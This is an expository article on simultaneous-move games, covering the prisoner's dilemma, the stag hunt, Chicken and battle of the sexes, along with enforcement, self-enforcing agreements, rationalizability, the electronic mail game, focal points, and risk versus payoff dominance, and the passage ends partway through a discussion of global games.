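# Simultaneous-move games and coordination without a binding agreement

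## What is a simultaneous-move game, and what would a binding agreement add?

In a simultaneous-move game, two or more players each choose an action without observing the others' choices, and each player's result depends on what all of them choose. Two firms submitting sealed bids for the same contract are in such a game, and so are two drivers heading towards each other on a road wide enough for one car.

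A description of a game lists the players, the actions open to each of them, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The players may be people, firms, governments or pieces of software. A payoff is a number that is higher for combinations the player likes better. With two players and two actions each, the game fits in a small table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet shows the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

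Payoffs represent everything a player cares about in the outcome, not just money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) points out in a footnote that if payoffs were only sums of money, a perfectly rational player might give some up out of concern for the other player's income. A proper payoff table already includes that concern. It also includes any guilt a player would feel about breaking their word, so a player who feels enough guilt has different payoffs and is playing a different game.

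Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, define a simultaneous-move game as one in which no player knows the others' plans when choosing their own. The players need not act at the same time. A firm that seals its bid on Monday and a rival that seals its bid on Friday move simultaneously, as long as the rival hasn't seen Monday's bid. If it has, the game is sequential, and the analysis may give quite different results. Experimenters also make moves simultaneous by withholding information. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, seated twenty people per session at computer terminals in two rooms, and passed each decision on to the opponent only after everyone in both rooms had decided.

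### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do or are expected to do. If u(a, b) is the payoff of a player who plays a while the others play b, then a is a best response to b when u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) for every alternative a′. The best response usually changes with b. If one action is the player's only best response whatever the others do, that action is dominant, and the player can choose it without predicting what the others will do.

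A player who settles on one action uses a pure strategy. A player can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, with the probabilities adding up to one.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Each strategy is a best response to the others. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Because the definition considers only changes by one player at a time, two players can be in an equilibrium that both dislike if they would have to change strategies together to improve on it.

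A reader can find the pure equilibria of a small table mechanically by marking the row player's best payoff in each column and the column player's best payoff in each row. Any cell with both marks is an equilibrium.

### Four reference games

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two prisoners, each of whom can do better by confessing at the other's expense.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
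|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore dominant for both players, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

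In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), by the mathematician Robert Aumann.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, a hunter gets 9 by joining in and 8 by hunting a hare. If the other goes for a hare, a hunter gets 7 by doing the same and nothing by going for the stag. Neither action is dominant, and the game has two pure equilibria, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses the same structure for two generals. Both get 4 from peace and 2 from war, while a general who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and leaves the neighbour with 0. One of the games that Clark and colleagues ran in Manchester also has this payoff ordering,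 with 1000, 900, 700 and 0 points.

Chicken is the game of the two drivers.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight (7 against 6), and the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve (2 against 0). The pure equilibria are therefore the two cells in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Swerving together is not an equilibrium. The Academy's example is a territorial dispute in which each country may mobilise its army. If only one mobilises, it takes the territory unopposed, and if both do, they probably go to war. The Academy adds that if backing down were even worse than war, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. In the table above, changing the lone swerver's payoff from 2 to −1 would make going straight the better choice against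 either action.

Battle of the sexes describes two people who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, here a concert and a play.

| Battle of the sexes | Concert | Play |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Play** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, since anyone who departs alone from either of them ends up with 0. The row player would rather have the concert and the column player the play. (Stag hunt, Chicken and battle of the sexes each have a further equilibrium in mixed strategies.)

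### What an enforcer changes

A binding agreement is one that an outside party or a mechanism enforces, so that breaking it is impossible or does not pay. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract to cooperate, and a court takes a fine f, measured in payoff units, from anyone who defects. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − f, which is worse than 3 once f exceeds 2. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − f, which is worse than 0 once f exceeds 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant. With a fine of 3 the game looks like this:

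| With a fine of 3 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Both players cooperate and get 3 each. Neither ever pays the fine, but it keeps them cooperating by lowering the payoff from defecting.

A fine below 1 changes nothing. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of Chicken. The best answer to a defector is now to cooperate, but the best answer to a cooperator is still to defect, so each player would like to be the one who defects. An unreliable court has a similar effect to a small fine, because the deterrent is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 10 is enough to make both players cooperate if the court catches one defector in four, but not if it catches one in six.

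Rewards can replace fines. Suppose that, before play, each player promises to pay the other an amount h for cooperating. If both cooperate, the two payments cancel and each keeps 3. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 but still owes h, so defecting leaves the player worse off than cooperating once h exceeds 2, the same threshold as before. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) give an example with payments of 10 on each side, in which mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, tested such a scheme with real subjects and reported an "encouraging level of support" for it, along with some evidence that people's tastes for cooperation and equity played a part. Rewards still require someone to enforce the payments.

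### Cooperative and non-cooperative theory

The two branches of game theory differ in whether someone can enforce the players' agreements. In a cooperative game, as Nash put it, the players may communicate and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire", so the analyst asks which of the available agreements the players would accept. A non-cooperative game has no umpire. The analyst starts from what each player can do alone, and any cooperation has to come from individual choices.

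The names "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" are unfortunate, and Osborne and Rubinstein complain about them. Players in a non-cooperative game need not be hostile, and they can cooperate, as two hunters do when they both go for the stag.

The two branches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same payoff table. A standard solution in cooperative theory is the core, the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on for all its members. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is in the core because a player acting alone can secure only 1, and the two together cannot both get more than 3, since no cell adds up to more than 6. Mutual defection is not in the core, because the pair can do better by cooperating. Cooperative theory therefore excludes the one outcome that non-cooperative theory predicts, entirely because it assumes an umpire who enforces agreements.

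*War and Peace*, Aumann's (2005) Nobel lecture, gives a less symmetrical case. Rowena decides whether she and Colin get 10 each, or whether she gets 100 and he gets 1. At the same moment, Colin decides whether to accept the division or cancel it, which leaves both with nothing. If they play only once, the only equilibrium is that Rowena takes the 100 and Colin accepts. With enforceable contracts, they could agree on 10 each. Rowena has a reason to sign because Colin can always cancel, so she is guaranteed nothing above zero without his consent. Without enforcement, Aumann says, the even split is "for practical purposes unachievable" in a game played once.

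Nash hoped to bring cooperative and non-cooperative game theory together by modelling the negotiation itself, so that offers and replies become moves in a larger non-cooperative game. He reported that he had solved all finite two-person cooperative games in this way, but admitted that it is difficult to find a convincing model of the negotiation. Osborne and Rubinstein do not accept that this makes the non-cooperative approach more basic, and they may well be right about game theory in general. The case for it is clearer when players have no enforcer, because they cannot choose a joint action. An analyst who assumes that they will carry out the best joint plan has in effect assumed an enforcer. Nash's original definition left communication out, but the non-cooperative framework can include it by treating a message as another move that does not bind anyone.

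### Taking the enforcer away

Suppose the players can talk and make promises, but no court will enforce them. In the prisoner's dilemma, both promise to cooperate. A player who believes the other's promise gains 2 by breaking their own (5 instead of 3), and a player who does not believe it gains 1 (1 instead of 0). Each player therefore does better by breaking the promise whether or not they trust the other, and gains more if they do.

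In the stag hunt, a hunter who trusts the other to keep the same promise would lose 1 by breaking it, getting 8 instead of 9, so he has every reason to keep it. A hunter who does not trust the other expects to gain 7 by breaking it. Neither is tempted to exploit the other, so the agreement fails only if one of them doubts it or suspects that the other does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms writes in *The Stag Hunt* that individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt the rational choice depends on what each player believes about the other. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom the Academy quotes, gave a grimmer example of the same problem, in which an armed householder and an armed burglar meet at night. Both want the burglar to just leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

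A fine for hunting hare could also settle the stag hunt, but it would have to be large. To make hunting stag dominant, the fine must make it the better choice even when the other hunter goes for a hare. In that case a hunter gets 0 from stag and 7 − f from hare, so we need 7 − f < 0, a fine above 7. That is more than three times the fine needed in the prisoner's dilemma, even though no one in the stag hunt gains by betraying a partner who hunts stag.

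An agreement is self-enforcing if each party wants to keep it without outside enforcement, as long as it expects the others to keep it. In a simultaneous-move game played once, an agreement is self-enforcing exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. The deal to hunt stag meets this condition, but the deals to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and to swerve together in Chicken do not. In Chicken, each driver gains 1 by going straight instead, so a fine of just over 1 would be enough to enforce the deal. In battle of the sexes, either matching plan would hold, but the players lack a way to settle whose favourite they go to.

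In *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, the economist Eric van Damme (1991) treats Nash equilibrium as necessary but not sufficient for a rule of behaviour to be self-enforcing. If the rule is not an equilibrium, at least one person who believes in it has a reason to depart from it. His main example of an equilibrium that is not self-enforcing has moves in sequence and rests on a plan that a player would drop if called on to carry it out. Aumann separately questioned whether, in the stag hunt, a listener learns anything from a promise to hunt stag.

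Van Damme also distinguishes three questions: which agreements are self-enforcing, how players come to reach one, and which one they are likely to reach. In the stag hunt, an agreement to play Stag and an agreement to play Hare are both self-enforcing because each is a Nash equilibrium, so knowing which agreements are self-enforcing is not enough to predict what the two hunters will do.

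## Why does rationality alone not tell the players what to do?

Suppose one of the two hunters in the stag hunt sets off first, and the other sees where he goes before choosing. The second hunter's best response is to copy the first. The first hunter can work this out in advance, so he knows he is choosing between 9 for the stag and 7 for a hare. He goes for the stag, and both get 9.

This method is backward induction. The analyst starts with the last move, works out what the player there would do, and then moves back one step at a time. In the stag hunt it needs very little. The second hunter has seen the first one's choice, so he has nothing to predict. The first hunter only has to know the second one's payoffs and expect him to take the larger of two amounts. He can even afford some doubt about this: if a hare is worth 7 to him, the stag is the better choice as long as he thinks the other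 will join him with a probability above 7/9. (Moving first would settle Chicken as well, in favour of the driver who does it.)

Backward induction is more questionable in longer games, because it requires players to keep expecting rational play from someone who has just played irrationally. Van Damme reports extensive criticism of that assumption. The problem doesn't arise here, because the first hunter has seen no moves yet and the second has no later moves to predict.

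If the first hunter's move is hidden and the payoffs stay the same, the second hunter still wants to copy him but doesn't know what he chose. He has to guess, and a sensible guess depends on what the first hunter expects of him, which depends on what the first hunter thinks the second expects. Neither hunter knows the other's choice when he makes his own, so they can't use backward induction.

### How sure does a hunter have to be?

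Each hunter knows all the payoffs but is still unsure what the other will do. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty. Let p be the probability that a hunter assigns to the other going for the stag. Going for the stag has an expected payoff of 9p. Hunting a hare pays 8 if the other goes for the stag and 7 if he doesn't, so its expected payoff is 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. The stag is better if 9p > 7 + p, which means p > 7/8. At p = 7/8, both actions have an expected payoff of 7.875 and the hunter is indifferent.

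The threshold is high because a hunter loses 7 by wrongly trusting the other and only 1 by wrongly distrusting him. If he is 80 per cent confident that the other will hunt the stag, hunting the stag is worth 7.2 on average and hunting hares is worth 7.8. Two rational hunters who each think the other will probably go for the stag can therefore both end up hunting hares.

In Clark and colleagues' game with payoffs of 1000, 900, 700 and 0 points, the threshold is also 7/8. When the Manchester subjects could not talk, they tended to settle on the safe action. Over all ten rounds, both members of a pair took the risky action only 5.5 per cent of the time. In another 27 per cent of cases, one took the risky action and the other the safe one, which is not an equilibrium. Subjects therefore took the risky action in about 19 per cent of their choices, far below 7/8, so anyone who had noticed how the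 others behaved was right to play safe.

### Which actions can a rational player justify?

A rational player assigns probabilities to what the others may do and picks an action with the highest expected payoff. Rationality alone doesn't restrict what a player believes about the others, so a rational player may even expect them to do something stupid. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what more we can infer from the players' rationality and from what they know. Bernheim assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that all the players know that everyone is rational, all know that all know it, and so on without end.

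An action is rationalizable if a player can defend it with beliefs that pass this test at every level. The player must have a belief about the other's action that makes their own action a best response. The action they expect from the other must itself be a best response to something the other could believe, and so on. For a hunter who goes for the stag, the chain runs like this:

- I hunt the stag because I expect you to hunt the stag.
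- I expect you to do so because I think you expect me to hunt the stag.
- I think you expect this because I think you believe that I expect you to hunt the stag.

The chain can continue forever without contradiction. The same is true with "hare" in place of "stag", so both actions are rationalizable.

In the battle of the sexes, suppose Rowena is the row player and Colin is the column player. Rowena goes to the concert because she thinks Colin expects her to insist on it and will go there too. Colin goes to the play because he thinks Rowena expects him to insist on it and will give in. Neither has made an error of reasoning, but each spends the evening alone with a payoff of 0.

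Rowena and Colin can miss each other even with less stubborn beliefs. If Rowena thinks that Colin will go to the concert with probability q, the concert is worth 2q to her and the play 1 − q, so she goes to the concert whenever q is above 1/3. Similarly, Colin goes to the play whenever he thinks the probability that Rowena will go there is above 1/3. If each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either event, they go to their own favourites and miss each other. Two rational drivers in Chicken can also crash if each goes straight, believing that the other will swerve.

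Knowing that the others are rational does exclude some actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives this example, in which Ann picks the row and Bob the column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob always does better with Left than with Right, so a rational Bob never plays Right. Bottom is good for Ann only against Right, so once she realises that Bob will not play Right, she has no reason to play Bottom. This leaves Top and Middle for Ann and Left and Centre for Bob, and no more actions can be eliminated. Ann and Bob would both like to reach one of the two cells where each gets 3, but they can't work out which one from common belief in each other's rationality alone.

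The same procedure solves the prisoner's dilemma by removing cooperation at the first step, but it removes no strategies in the stag hunt, Chicken or the battle of the sexes.

Rationality alone does not always lead players to the equilibrium, even when a game has only one. In an example from Bernheim, each player has four strategies, and in the only equilibrium both play their second. Player A can nevertheless justify playing his first if he expects B to play her third. B would play her third if she expected A to play his third, A would play his third if he expected B to play her first, and B would play her first if she expected A to play his first. That returns to the start of the chain, so the reasoning can repeat indefinitely. Bernheim adds that the players might even prefer this to the equilibrium. If they use only their first and third strategies and are equally likely to outguess each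 other, each can expect a payoff of 3.5, compared with 3 in the equilibrium.

Van Damme takes from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook the point that a rule of behaviour can be self-enforcing only if it is an equilibrium. This point assumes a rule that gives each player one recommendation and that everyone accepts, so it does not show that rational players must choose equilibrium strategies. The hunters have no such rule. Bernheim thinks that players who expect an equilibrium are relying on a psychological hypothesis about each other, which may or may not be plausible in a given game. If the players had talked beforehand and agreed on an equilibrium, he thinks they would be unlikely to depart from it, though doing so could still be rational.

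Bernheim also doubts that repetition would lead players to an equilibrium. He argues that if they don't know the game is being repeated, nothing links one round to the next, and if they do know, they are playing a new and larger game. But this leaves out people who play the same game against a series of strangers and learn from experience what strangers tend to do, which they couldn't work out by reasoning alone. Clark and colleagues' subjects met a different opponent in each round, and most settled on the safe action.

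### What would the players have to know?

Van Damme remarks that a Nash equilibrium requires "common and correct conjectures", where a conjecture is the set of probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what the players would have to know for their conjectures to form an equilibrium. They use "know" to mean "assign probability 1 to".

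If every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their actions are almost by definition a Nash equilibrium, since each is choosing a best response to what the others actually do. But players in a simultaneous-move game usually don't know what the others will do.

Their theorem for two players instead assumes that both players know both payoff functions, that each knows the other is rational, and that each knows the other's conjecture. The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. This follows because Colin knows that Rowena is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him. He therefore thinks she might choose only actions that are best responses to that conjecture. The same reasoning applies to the actions Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Each conjecture then contains only best responses to the other, which is what an equilibrium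 requires.

Rowena and Colin missed each other because she was sure that he would go to the concert, while he was sure that she would go to the play. If she had known what he expected, she would have predicted that he would go to the play instead.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will meet, because their conjectures are in equilibrium but their actions may not be. Suppose Rowena thinks that Colin will go to the play with probability 2/3, Colin thinks that Rowena will go to the concert with probability 2/3, and both know this. These conjectures form the mixed equilibrium of the game. Each player is indifferent between the two events, so neither can rule out either action for the other. If their behaviour matches the probabilities, they miss each other with probability 5/9.

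With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. Everyone must still know the payoffs and that the others are rational, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge, and the players must share a common prior. A common prior means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Under these conditions, all the other players hold the same conjecture about any given player, and the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

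The extra conditions are needed partly because two players may disagree about a third. But agreement isn't enough either, as an example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and a third player, Matt, can bet on whether they match. The bet pays him 3 if they match and nothing if they don't, and he gets 2 for certain if he declines. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each independently play heads half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt declines. In the example, Matt agrees that each of them is equally likely to show heads or tails, but thinks they will match three times out of four. The bet is now worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players have a common prior, it is common knowledge that they are rational, and each knows what the others expect. Their conjectures still don't form an equilibrium, because they are not common knowledge.

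The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. They are very demanding for strangers who meet once, because Rowena has to know with certainty what probabilities Colin has in mind. As an example of how someone could know this, Aumann and Brandenburger suggest a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers like her, though they don't want to make too much of the story. The case is fairly special because the buyer can work out the salesman's conjecture from a body of data, and two hunters who have never met have no such data.

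### Can many messages replace common knowledge?

Players who lack common knowledge can't always get close enough to it by sending messages back and forth. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which this fails, however many messages arrive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls the two players Lizzi and Joanna. Each chooses plan A or plan B. With probability 0.51 the world is in a state where A is the right plan for both, and with probability 0.49 it is in a state where B is. Take the following payoffs:

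| A is right | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 1, −3 |
| **B** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

| B is right | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 1, −3 |
| **B** | −3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A is dominant in the first table. The second table has the structure of a stag hunt. B gives each player 2 if both choose it, but a player who chooses it alone loses 3. A player who knows that B is right should choose it only if the probability that the other will too is above 3/4.

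Only Lizzi learns which state has occurred. Her computer sends Joanna a message if B is right and nothing if A is right. Joanna's computer automatically confirms the message, Lizzi's automatically confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with a small probability ε, and the exchange ends at the first loss. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and chooses a plan.

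1. If Lizzi's count is 0, she knows that A is right, and she chooses A.
2. If Joanna's count is 0, she has received nothing. Either A is right (probability 0.51), or B is right and the network lost the first message (probability 0.49ε). The first case is more likely, and in it Lizzi chooses A. Joanna chooses A too.
3. If Lizzi's count is 1, she knows that B is right, but she has had no confirmation. Either the network lost her message, which has probability ε, or it delivered her message and lost the reply, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, with a probability of 1/(2 − ε). In that case Joanna's count is 0 and she chooses A. Lizzi therefore gives less than 1/2 to Joanna choosing B, when she would need more than 3/4, so she chooses A.
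4. If Joanna's count is 1, she has received Lizzi's message and sent a confirmation, but heard nothing back. Again it is slightly more likely that the network lost her own message than that it lost the answer to it. If it lost hers, Lizzi's count is 1 and she chooses A. Joanna chooses A.

The same step applies to a count of 2, 3 or 300, so neither player ever chooses B, even when both know that B is right, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels. If the network loses one message in a hundred, a chain that has started runs for about a hundred messages on average, and the players still get 0 instead of 2. According to *Faulty Communication*, the conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

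Oddly, the confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose that Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's never replies. If the network loses one message in a hundred, Lizzi is 99 per cent sure that Joanna knows, which is well above 3/4. It is then an equilibrium for Lizzi to choose B whenever B is right and for Joanna to choose B whenever she gets the message. If the computers do send confirmations and Lizzi receives none, her confidence that Joanna knows drops to just under a half.

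*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) restores coordination in another way, by having a mediator inform both players symmetrically. This works if messages fail rarely enough, and the limit depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs above, if each message is lost independently, a player who receives one can safely act on it as long as the chance of losing a message is below one in four.

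In their textbook, Osborne and Rubinstein themselves doubt that real people would behave as Rubinstein's result predicts. They find it hard to imagine that a player who sees the number 17 on the screen would not choose B, and they suspect that people don't reason by mathematical induction. If they are right, a perfectly rational player should also behave differently. Suppose Lizzi believes that Joanna will choose B whenever her count is 3 or more. If Lizzi's own count is 5, Joanna's is 4 or 5, so Lizzi should choose B as well. Lizzi can follow every step of the proof and still choose B if she doubts that Joanna will follow it. The paradox therefore requires players who complete the whole induction and expect each other to complete it.

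### How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

In large games, the players may also be unable to find an equilibrium, even if they would all be happy to play it. Nash's proof guarantees that one exists but doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players. Chen and Deng, in *Settling the Complexity of Two-Player Nash Equilibrium* (2006), proved the same for two. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists, because it lies at the end of a path whose beginning is known. The path may be exponentially long, however, and nobody knows a general shortcut. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt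 that one exists. (With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, so the task is to approximate them.)

Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. Gilboa and Zemel showed in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (1989) that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a specified payoff. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which no one has found an efficient general method.

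These are all worst-case results about how computing time grows with the size of the tables in the hardest games. We can't use them to predict how long a particular game will take to solve. One simple method for two players is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability and then solve for the probabilities. A computer can easily try the roughly one million combinations that arise when each player has ten actions, and a person can work through the nine that arise with two actions each on paper. The two hunters can therefore find every equilibrium of their game in a few minutes, but they still won't know whether to hunt the stag.

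## How can players settle on the same equilibrium without talking?

People often know things about a situation that aren't in its payoff table, and this knowledge can help them coordinate. Schelling asked a group of students to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York City but could not arrange a place or time. Any place would do, as long as both people chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

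People traditionally meet at Grand Central, so each student could expect a stranger to think of it, and to expect others to think of it too, even though it is no better as a meeting place than a bar or a library. An option that players choose because it stands out in this way is called a focal point.

### What makes an option stand out?

Schelling tried several such problems on small groups. In one, two people win a prize if both name heads or both name tails. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in the first role and 15 of the 22 in the second. In another, three people had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. ABC was chosen by 9 of the 12 people in the first role, 10 of the 12 in the second and 14 of the 16 in the third. If we matched these people at random, a pair would agree on heads or tails about 58 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than if they tossed coins.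 A group of three would agree on the order of the letters about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if each person chose an order at random.

A focal point can also settle a conflict of interest. Suppose two people each write down a claim to part of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims add up to $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Any division of the whole amount is an equilibrium, including $99 for one person and $1 for the other, but 36 of Schelling's 40 subjects claimed $50. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that a tiny difference in payoffs may be enough to settle a game of Chicken, because both countries may expect the one with slightly more to gain from the disputed territory to mobilise. This works only if they notice the same difference, because both will mobilise if each believes it has more to gain.

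People may find focal points by asking what someone would choose without thinking about the other players. If most people who say the first thing that comes to mind say heads, then heads is the best response to them and to anyone else who has worked this out. Michael Bacharach argued instead that players think of themselves as a team and ask what the team should do.

Both accounts depend on the names of the actions. In the heads-or-tails game, swapping the two names leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a rule based only on payoffs can't select heads without also selecting tails. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, makes a similar point with two traffic problems. Two drivers who meet head-on must both keep left or both keep right. At a crossroads, one driver must go and the other must stop. In both cases the drivers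 get 1 if they coordinate and 0 if they don't, and a traditional analysis treats the two problems as the same game. But a convention such as "keep left" solves the first problem, while "go" doesn't solve the second, because both drivers would follow it.

Schelling compared deducing a focal point from theory to trying to prove that a joke is funny. He thought game theorists needed help from experimental psychology. We have to test whether two strangers, or two AI systems, find the same option prominent, because that depends partly on what they know. For example, someone who has never heard of Grand Central won't choose it as a place to meet in New York.

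### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together stands out because it gives each hunter 9 instead of 7. This equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe an argument for hunting the stag that goes back to Schelling. The hunters know that they would persuade each other to hunt the stag if they could talk, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson don't find this wholly convincing, because it comes close to assuming that the two hunters reason as one. They ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a certain other person accepts a similar bet, but loses you $90,000 if that person declines. Both players accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium,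 but you should accept only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the other person will. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk first.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a criterion in 1988 that takes this danger into account. For each equilibrium of a two-by-two game, we work out how much each player would lose by leaving it alone, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In Aumann's stag hunt, the calculation is:

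| Equilibrium | Payoff to each | Payoff from leaving alone | Loss | Product of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt the stag** | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| **Both hunt hares** | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 × 7 = 49 |

Hunting hares is risk-dominant by a wide margin. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. A hunter who believes this expects a payoff of 4.5 from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting hares.

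Unlike payoff dominance, risk dominance depends on what players get when they fail to coordinate. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives a version of the game in which a lone stag hunter gets 6.9 instead of 0, while the payoffs in both equilibria stay the same. A player who switches from hare to stag alone now loses only 0.1, so the product of the two players' losses from leaving the hare equilibrium falls from 49 to 0.01, and the stag becomes risk-dominant.

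When the two criteria disagreed, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, although they knew its justification was questionable. Their theory therefore recommended the stag. In a 1995 passage that Charness quotes, Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to drop payoff dominance and use risk dominance alone. The theory he proposed that year, in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses this to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable one.

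Schelling had taken an intermediate position on the two generals who must choose between peace and war. War is risk-dominant in their game, with a product of 2 × 2 = 4 against 1 for peace. Schelling nevertheless thought peace was the most plausible outcome if both generals were rational, made no mistakes and had no doubts about each other's payoffs. But he thought a little nervousness about the other side's intentions could be contagious enough to destroy the peace.

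### How small doubts spread

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme formalize this contagion by studying games in which the payoffs are drawn at random from a range and each player observes them with a small private error. They call these global games.

Suppose a successful stag hunt is worth 1 to each of two hunters, going after the stag alone is worth 0, and hunting hares is worth x, which depends on how many hares are in the forest. At first, the hunters have no reason to think one value of x more likely than another. Each then looks around and makes his own estimate of x, which is very accurate but not perfect.

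1. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 hunts hares whatever the other does, because even a successful stag hunt would be worth less to him.
2. A hunter whose estimate is just below 1 would join a stag hunt if he were sure of the other. But the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than his own, so there is roughly an even chance that the other has seen enough hares to give up on the stag. Going for the stag is therefore worth only about 1/2, and he hunts hares too.
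3. A hunter with a slightly lower estimate can work this out, and now has the same worry about a partner whose estimate is a little higher than his own. The argument continues downwards as long as x is above 1/2.
4. If x is below 0, hunting hares is worse than coming home with nothing, and a hunter goes for the stag whatever the other does. A similar argument runs upwards from there as long as x is below 1/2.

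The hunters therefore go for the stag when their estimates of x are below 1/2 and for hares when they are above it. Risk dominance switches from one equilibrium to the other at the same value. In Aumann's stag hunt, where hares are the better choice at even odds, doubts of this kind would lead both hunters to hunt hares.

More accurate estimates don't help. If the hunters can measure x to one part in a million, the argument takes smaller steps but still ends at 1/2. If x is actually 0.6, both hunters know that a successful stag hunt would be better for both of them, and each knows that the other knows it, but it isn't common knowledge. Van Damme and Carlsson compare this with Rubinstein's electronic mail game, where a remote possibility also determines what players do in situations far from it.

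The result depends on what the hunters are unsure about. Van Damme and Carlsson give another example, in which each hunter may come across a hare while waiting for the stag. This happens with a small probability ε, independently for each hunter, and a hunter who sees a hare runs after it. For a hunter who sees no hare, staying out of the hunt is worth λ, which is less than 1. If there are n hunters and the hunt fails unless all of them take part, there is an equilibrium in which everyone who sees no hare hunts the stag, provided that

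(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ λ.

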